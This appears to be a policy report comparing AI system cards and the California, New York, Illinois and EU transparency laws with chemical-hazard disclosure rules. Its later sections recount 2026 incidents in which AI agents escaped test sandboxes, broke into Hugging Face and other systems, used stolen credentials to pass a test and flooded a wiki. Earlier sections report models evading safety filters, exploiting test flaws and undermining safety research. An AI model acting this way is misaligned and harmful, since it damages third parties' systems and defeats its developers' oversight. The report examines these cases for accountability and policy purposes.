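Anthropic sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its Responsible Scaling Policy and reports in a system card how each new model compares with them. It also publishes risk reports (the August 2026 one has redactions) and a separate compliance framework on how it meets Californian and EU rules. OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework, and its system cards are on its *Deployment safety* website. In autumn 2026, the site also listed updates to cards that were only weeks old, and separate cards for a classifier for images of child sexual abuse and for an image generator.

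New system cards can come out within months of each other, whereas Seveso III allows up to five years between mailings to a plant's neighbours. Anthropic published cards for three successive versions of its Fable and Mythos models between June and November 2026, so someone who had read the June card was two versions behind by mid-November.

Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and by the end of the month it had corrected some health-test scores, removed a chart to reduce confusion, and added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. A dated log at the top of the card lists these changes. Companies have documented changes to their safety frameworks less well. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear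 justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes.

### A system card beside Seveso's list

Annex V of Seveso III lists the facts that a hazardous plant's neighbours must be able to find, and it is a useful checklist for what a system card contains. The table compares the annex's main items with Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

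| Annex V item | Closest match in the system card |
|---|---|
| Operator's name and address | Anthropic, with Anthropic Ireland as provider in the European Economic Area; a link to a support page |
| Confirmation that the rules apply | A reference to the company's compliance framework for California and the EU |
| What the site does | A description of the model and its training |
| Dangerous substances and their hazards | Assessments of the model's ability to help make weapons, attack computers and automate AI research |
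| Main accident scenarios and their effects | Threat models, such as a person with basic technical training making a known weapon; no section on effects on the public |
| Control measures | Filters, restricted access to the less guarded version, monitoring of use inside the company |
| Date of the last official inspection | Tests by outside groups such as METR, a research organisation, but no official inspection |
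| How people will receive a warning | No section |
| What to do in an accident | No section |
| The emergency plan for the area outside | No section |
| Where to learn more | Links to the scaling policy, the risk report and the support page |

"No section" means that no heading in the card's contents list covers the subject. The card's more than 200 pages could still include a passing remark, but a person looking for instructions would not know where to find it. The card for version 5.2 seems to follow the same plan. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that card in order, and the main section numbers match.

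The card covers the hazard itself well, including information a company might prefer to leave out. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour as "low" rather than "very low". Its monitoring caught the model working around safety filters in rare cases, and an outside tester saw the model use a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

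The accident scenarios are less complete. Anthropic's summary gives a verbal rating but, unlike an American chemical plant's worst-case scenario, no estimate of how many people an accident could reach. Such an estimate would be much harder to make for a model, because it would depend on who misused the model and what they attacked. But a reader can't tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

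A system card and a Seveso leaflet differ most in the last rows of the table. The omission is understandable for some hazards, since a company can't tell a family much that would help against an unknown person planning to release a pathogen. Advice would be more useful against computer attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It then describes OpenAI's own precautions but offers no advice to anyone else. A dental practice, for example, could benefit from even basic advice, such as to install security updates sooner and keep an offline backup of its records.

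A system card resembles the safety report that an upper-tier plant produces under Seveso III. The card is better in one way, because anyone can download it without having to request it. But Seveso III also requires someone to turn the technical analysis into advice for people living nearby, and no one has that job for a system card.

### Length, language and reading level

OpenAI's overview comes closest to a leaflet. It covers GPT-6 Astra in about 800 words and seven points, one of which plainly admits that the model has become harder to monitor. The sentence about security flaws is easy enough to follow, but a reader without technical training would probably give up where OpenAI says that the model achieves "a Pareto improvement" (it refuses more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones) and that there is no evidence of "steganographic CoT reasoning" (hiding one line of thought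 inside text that seems to be about something else).

The full documents are much longer. The contents list of Anthropic's September card runs to page 210, and about 40 of those pages cover what the model does well, such as programming and office work. OpenAI put its assessment of the most severe risks on page 71 of the GPT-6 Astra card. It improved on this in its next major card by moving the material forward, and Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, found the biology tests on pages 7 to 22.

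The system cards on both companies' sites are in English. OpenAI has translated at least part of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, into Thai, so a customer in Bangkok can read about the product's abilities in their own language. The American chemical rule's test is which languages people commonly speak near the plant, and it has no obvious equivalent for a worldwide public. A chatbot can translate a system card quite well, but that helps only people who already know the card exists.

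### How good the documents are

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed study of safety frameworks so far. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, the relevant quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

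Some of the criteria may be unrealistic for such a young industry, so the study also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That company would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. There, the company would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

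Two of the weaknesses matter especially to outsiders. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, it is very hard to show later that it broke the promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for the companies' own learning than for holding them to account.

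These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a firm may take excellent precautions despite a vague framework, or fail to follow a detailed one. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on this study. Publishing the reasoning for every score reduces this problem, since a company can point to the exact line it disputes. Some companies will have revised their frameworks since the scoring, so the ranking may be out of date.

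The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, covers more topics, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had added new questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall. Similar gaps are still easy to find in 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's June models, lists their size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Researchers badly want these details, but for the public exposed to the risks, they matter less than what a model can do and what safeguards restrain it.

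Some cards have come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model. More recently, OpenAI has published cards for its leading models promptly. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, the day of the model's public release, so outsiders received it only on the day they were exposed to the model's risks.

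The best later assessment of the cards' quality is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula. It compares that card, from June 2026, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It examines whether outsiders could check the reported results, but doesn't test the models. It finds that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on private tests, very large computing budgets or versions of the model that Anthropic doesn't sell.

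The analysts also objected to the presentation. British government testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, for example by working against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in other text and at handling self-harm. Anthropic reported all this, but the analysts thought it did so quietly and under a reassuring headline. They found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and judged Anthropic better than its competitors at comparing its models with others. Whether a headline is too reassuring is a matter of opinion, but the setbacks were in Anthropic's card, and people with the time to compare several long documents found them.

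System cards are hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because its tests, data and grading methods keep changing. It has good reason to change them, since models now get nearly perfect marks on some older tests. But a newspaper can't compare scores from year to year as easily as it can compare toxic-release figures, except where the company has rerun the new test on an old model.

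### Who reads them

A small group of specialists reads the cards closely and quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published a long review of the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card on 11 November, two days after Anthropic announced the models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The GPT-6.2 review followed ten days later. In that review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz explains that much of a card has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as one would expect. Mowshowitz tries to skip those parts.

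Journalists and market analysts also use the cards. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* and Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, both reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. eWeek took this from the safety overview, where OpenAI listed it as one of seven main points. OpenAI deserves credit for putting it there, but this also suggests how much the press depends on what a company chooses to include in its summary, since a weakness described only on page 90 will be reported only if a journalist reads that far.

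AI developers regularly use the results their rivals publish. In its September system card, Anthropic says that its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards. This gives developers a commercial reason to publish test scores, but much less reason to publish advice for the public.

In June, Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5 system card that it had limited the model's help with building rival frontier models, and that these limits "will not be visible to the user". A reader on the forum Hacker News quoted the passage the same day. Two days later, Anthropic revised the card and noted that the earlier text had described the initial version of these safeguards. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that readers' attention may have contributed to the revision. Simula's analysts criticised the company for not explicitly telling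 users about the limits. Anthropic had disclosed them in the card, but the people who read the card are in practice a very different group from the model's users.

Officials have used the absence of a card as grounds for criticism. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was keeping them. Governments can get better technical information than a published card provides by testing models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have included its findings in their cards.

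### Experts acting for everyone else

Most people will never read a system card, and they don't need to if someone competent reads it and acts on what they find. The biosecurity group SecureBio showed how this can work when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The model went on sale on 17 November.

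Versions with the full production safeguards had already refused those requests, so the weakness SecureBio found was in a backup layer of protection. It was still worth fixing, and a household leaflet could not have led to the fix. But the fix came from private access before release. Nobody discovered the problem by reading a system card, and the public learned of it on 2 December, two weeks after the model had gone on sale. Publication may have helped indirectly, if OpenAI acted faster because it knew that SecureBio would publish.

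Readers can achieve less with the published text alone. Mowshowitz quotes the Mythos 5.2 card on a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished their task within 16 hours without the model, although no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that this fell short of Anthropic's next biological threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have crossed it. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic had made the wrong decision on a different threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9. Arguments like this make it harder for a company to set its thresholds carelessly, but the company doesn't have to answer them.

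The American experience with disclosing toxic releases partly supports relying on such readers, but the readers who mattered there included state officials who could write rules, while a newsletter writer can only persuade people.

None of these readers is accountable to the people exposed to the risks. SecureBio tests biology because that is its field, and it depends on OpenAI for early access. Mowshowitz looks for what is new, and Turner worked through the biology pages over a weekend. Anthropic says in its September card that the quality of Claude's answers varies by language. A family in Ankara might reasonably want to know whether its safeguards do too, but no outside expert has a duty to find out, and the family can't complain to anyone if none does.

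Being accountable doesn't guarantee good work either. Many of America's local emergency planning committees have stopped meeting, while the unpaid readers of system cards often publish within days and may well have more technical skill than the committees. But residents can sue a state commission that neglects its duties under the 1986 law. If the experts lose interest in system cards, or companies stop giving them access, the public has no right to a replacement and may not notice that they have gone.

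## What AI transparency laws publish and what they keep confidential

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers since 1 January 2026 to publish some of the documents they used to publish voluntarily. They must also report dangerous incidents to the state, which keeps those reports from the public. New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules.

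### What SB 53 makes companies publish

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A data centre performing 10^19 useful operations a second would take about 116 days to do this many. A covered company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that matter to the public apply only to these large developers.

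Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items describes the model's risks. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can publish all of this in a system card.

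The law treats a model as deployed only when the company makes it available for others to use, so internal use alone doesn't require a public report. Giving the model to outside testers doesn't require one either.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models. SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds but requires it to follow the framework it writes. This makes a voluntary promise binding, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A large developer now has 30 days to publish any material change to its framework and explain the reasons, which addresses the unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues criticised.

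SB 53 allows companies to redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe what kind of material they removed and why, to the extent they can without compromising those protections, and keep the full version for five years. They don't need anyone's approval for the redactions, and the law doesn't require them to weigh the public interest in disclosure. By contrast, chemical companies have to justify trade-secret claims to EPA, and under Seveso III a public authority makes any redactions to a safety report.

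The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. This provision may be the most useful to outside readers, because anyone who finds a company contradicting its own system card can take the evidence to the state's Attorney General.

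Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in under half an hour. The penalty section covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to publish its basic report or to report an incident.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The reporting rules center on catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting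 without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it);
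- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only item on this list that a company must report before any harm has happened. If thieves copied the weights of a very dangerous model but hadn't yet hurt anyone, SB 53 wouldn't require the company to tell the state. An employee responsible for managing such risks could have legal protection for reporting the theft to the Attorney General, if they reasonably believed it posed a specific and substantial danger to the public.

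Chemical law is stricter about near misses than AI transparency law. An American factory must report a chlorine release above a set quantity even if the gas blows away without harming anyone. The fixed threshold also leaves little room for argument, whereas an AI company has to judge whether a model's deception "materially" increased the risk. That judgement mattered after the agent break-ins of July 2026.

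### Reports that the public can't request

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That is much less time than Givaudan took to share its dioxin result in 1976, but SB 53 doesn't require the authority that receives the report to warn anyone.

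Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request state documents. SB 53 exempts the incident reports, the internal-deployment summaries and employees' whistleblower reports. The Legislature justified the exemption by saying that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

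That is a good reason to withhold details of a security flaw that a company hasn't fixed yet, but a much weaker reason for permanently exempting every report in full. Britain's blanket order on chemical safety reports had the same fault. The case for keeping whistleblower reports secret is stronger, since even an edited version could identify the employee.

Companies can still disclose their own incidents publicly. The Attorney General and the emergency office may also share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The listed recipients don't include people harmed by the incident. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the company has to keep.

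From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the emergency office to give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The law requires no yearly summary of the internal-deployment assessments, so the public may never learn anything from them.

Unlike the Toxics Release Inventory, California's yearly report on AI safety incidents will not name companies. There are so few frontier developers that the state may also have to omit much of the detail about incidents to avoid identifying a company. The total number of incidents could still show whether they are becoming more common, if companies report them consistently.

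### How California is running the system

The emergency office accepts reports through an online portal at its cybersecurity centre. Developers and members of the public can both use it to submit reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under the law, a report should include the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use. Someone outside the company would often struggle to give those reasons. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

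*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's official list of agency reports, shows that the first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027 and that the office has filed none so far. The list has a column for links, so the public will probably be able to read the summary there, although SB 53 requires only that it go to the Legislature and the governor.

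*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, treats several basic questions as still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort the incident information it receives. One of its writers has since joined the emergency office, which suggests that the office is hiring people who know the subject. Another now works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project works at OpenAI, so the guide also has some connection to the companies. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to recommend ways to expand incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

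According to the guide, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard, confidential reports can succeed even if the public never reads them, as long as officials use them well. State officials seem to have used toxic-release data well in regulating refineries, but journalists and researchers could also see that data and tell when officials were ignoring it.

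### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text of New York's law. Its thresholds, transparency report and four kinds of critical safety incident are almost word for word the same as California's, but it is stricter on some points. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, and they must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A company needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-deployment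 summaries. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation, according to a later New York State Senate bill.

New York also exempts incident reports and internal-deployment summaries from its public-records law, and the exemption still applies if the office shares an incident report with another government body. The office's yearly summaries start in 2028. The office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed ownership and contact details with it (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, 2026).

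Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed a frontier AI law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

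Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

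Illinois's audit requirement is the biggest improvement on California's law, because somebody outside the company will check whether it did what it promised in its framework, but the audit doesn't have to judge whether those promises were good enough. The Attorney General and the state emergency agency aren't entitled to much more than the public, since the Act gives them access to the audit report "with redactions". Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York, and like both New York and California it withholds incident reports and internal-deployment summaries. Its exemption for whistleblower reports refers to Section 30 of the Act, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, which looks like a drafting mistake. The first yearly summary is due by 1 January 2029.

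The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a sound argument for letting companies write their own frameworks, but it doesn't explain why an old incident report should stay secret after the company has fixed the problem.

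### What Europe sends to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

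The EU AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. The summary is more useful to an author checking whether a company copied their books than to someone worried about a cyberattack. The European Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

More safety information comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they are complying. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They promise to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company could argue that a particular summary wasn't necessary. They can also remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

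The code's incident rules cover more than California's. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. Theft of model weights can count as a serious breach even if nobody is injured.

These reports go to the AI Office, and Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests in the information they receive. A general EU law on access to documents may let people request the reports, but the Commission can refuse on grounds such as commercial interests. That law gives EU citizens and residents a right of access. The Commission may also answer requests from other people but doesn't have to.

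### Federal law and pre-emption

No comprehensive federal law had replaced the state rules by September 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). President Trump had tried to limit the state rules with an executive order of 11 December 2025, which told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress could override state law, but it had stalled while the states went ahead, according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

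The three states can each let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. In California, that rule doesn't have to require reports to the state, so the state's emergency office could stop receiving them. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from passing new laws on how developers manage catastrophic risk, so a town couldn't give itself powers over an AI company similar to those of a local chemical committee.

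### The regimes compared

| Question | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the information? | Anyone can read frameworks and transparency reports; the emergency office gets incident reports and internal-deployment summaries | The same split, with an office in the financial regulator | The same split, with the emergency agency and Attorney General | Anyone can read training summaries and what code signatories publish; the AI Office gets fuller reports |
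| What does the public learn? | Risk assessments in summary; anonymised incident totals from 2027 | The same, with totals from 2028 | The same, plus redacted audits from 2028; totals from 2029 | Training content; safety summaries where the code requires them |
| Do people have to ask? | No, but they have to find the website | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Who checks it? | The state reviews incidents; no compulsory audit | As in California | A yearly independent auditor, from 2028 | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
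| What can people do with it? | Report an incident or alert the Attorney General; no right to sue for penalties | As in California | As in California | Complain to national authorities; limited rights to complain to the AI Office |

None of the four regimes requires anyone to send safety instructions to the public.

### What a resident of Kenya or Brazil gets

A reader in Mombasa or Recife can read the same frameworks and transparency reports as one in San Francisco. The American laws require companies to list the languages their models support, but don't require them to translate the reports. The reader can also use the contact address that each company must provide, though the company has no duty to reply.

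The Kenyan's request for the underlying incident reports would fail in all three states, and so would a Californian's. In Europe, the Kenyan is worse off than a local resident, because only EU citizens and residents have the right to request the Commission's documents.

People abroad can report a critical safety incident to the three American states, because the laws accept reports from "a member of the public" without requiring that person to live there, but the state can ignore the report. The EU's AI Act lets anyone who believes someone has broken it complain to a national market surveillance authority. But the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and the Act gives companies that build products on those models the specific right to complain to the AI Office. A software firm in São Paulo that sells such a product in Europe therefore has a clearer way to complain than a hospital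 in the same city whose records an AI agent has damaged.

No member of the public, foreign or American, can sue for penalties under the three state laws, which is a loss compared with the citizen suits that the 1986 chemical law allows. An injured person can still bring an ordinary claim for damages, and a company's published framework could help show what it had promised to do. The exemptions cover only records requests, so a court might still order a company to hand over its incident report. Someone abroad would find it harder to get an American court to hear the case. In 1986 a federal judge in New York sent the Bhopal victims' claims against Union Carbide to the Indian courts.

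California's law includes no right to a warning. Its definition of catastrophic risk isn't limited to American victims, so a company could have to file a report with California about an attack that seriously injured 51 people in Mombasa, but the state would have no duty to tell anyone in Kenya. The EU's Seveso III Directive does impose such a duty between member states.

### Access by address and access by office

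How much people can see in the chemical reading rooms depends partly on where they live or work. The AI laws don't make this distinction, so someone who lives next door to Anthropic's headquarters has no more right to see an incident report than someone in Recife. In California and Illinois, only officials with a specific need to know may see the internal-deployment summaries.

This is more logical than a six-mile limit for a hazard without a location. But it gives the general public no access to the confidential reports, while the reading rooms at least admit people from outside the area. It also disadvantages people abroad in a less obvious way, because Brazilians, unlike Californians, can't vote out a governor who ignores the reports.

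More officials could see the confidential reports without the public seeing them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's Act allows its office to send them to "other governmental entities" and doesn't require these to be American, so the office could perhaps share one with a ministry in Nairobi. The EU's AI Act explicitly lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement to protect it. A Brazilian regulator with such an agreement could learn about an incident and warn people in Recife, but only if the Commission chose to share the report.

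## Who was told about the AI agent break-ins of 2026

During 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic left the environments where the companies were testing or training them and got into other organisations' computers. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, and both companies had safety frameworks and system cards on their websites. But a victim couldn't learn from a published framework that an agent had been inside its systems. Somebody had to notice the break-in, work out whose agent it was and tell the victim.

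The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack without outside help and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure said that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. The company didn't know whose model was responsible.

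OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to agents misbehaving on the company's research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

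OpenAI (2026) said in its public post that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI claimed that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because OpenAI detected agents attacking its own network but learned of the attack on Hugging Face from that company's announcement. Hugging Face therefore knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, unlike at Seveso, where the company knew about the dioxin days before the town.

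OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, a team there saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July outage hadn't understood the significance of the agents' actions.

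OpenAI did promptly notify one outside company during those weeks. On 6 July, a day after finding the damage, it told JFrog, which makes the software behind the internal service, about a security flaw. Security researchers have long reported flaws to the software's maker, but there was no similar custom of warning the owners of websites that escaped agents might visit.

### When each victim found out

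The dates are much less complete for the other cases. Information Age reported in November, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal in June and that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

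DSEwiki, a German website for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents then wrote roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September, the same day Reuters reported the case. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the case.

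Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

| Incident | When it happened | Who detected it | When the victim was told | When an authority was told | When the public was told |
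|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Already knew of the attack; learned whose agents they were on 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI also told authorities, on an unstated date | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | — | September | September (the government was the victim) | By November |
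| DSEwiki, Germany | From mid-May | Outside researchers; OpenAI reportedly already knew | — | — | 4 September by researchers and Reuters; 5 September by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four incidents | — | — | — | — | 30 July to 9 September, by Anthropic |

A dash means that the accounts cited here give no date, so a company may have notified a victim or an authority privately.

Even with these gaps, the delays vary widely. Hugging Face learned its attacker's identity a week after the attack ended, while Australia waited between two and four months. The public learned about the German wiki nearly four months after the agents started posting there. First notices could also be incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later admitted their incidents had gone further than they first said.

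Hugging Face's notice was the most useful to people who might need to protect themselves. The company recommended that users replace their access tokens, which work much like passwords, and check recent activity on their accounts. It also gave a contact address for anyone who thought they were affected. These instructions resemble those in a Seveso leaflet, and people could follow them without knowing who the attacker was. In a comment below the notice, one reader asked whether a feed would notify them of future incidents. In a post five days later, OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its models but gave ordinary account holders no instructions.

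The law encourages this division of labour. California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the developer whose models did the hacking had no comparable duty to tell the public. So the duty to warn customers fell on the victim, which didn't yet know where the attack had come from.

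### Why California received no mandatory report

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". KQED's explanation is that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

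The wording of the law leaves more room for argument. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the attack with each part of the definition. Only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply, because the other three require death, injury or very large damage. An incident must meet all three elements of that category.

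The first element is deception. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But they might have used every means available without trying to hide it, and in July the public had no way to tell which was true.

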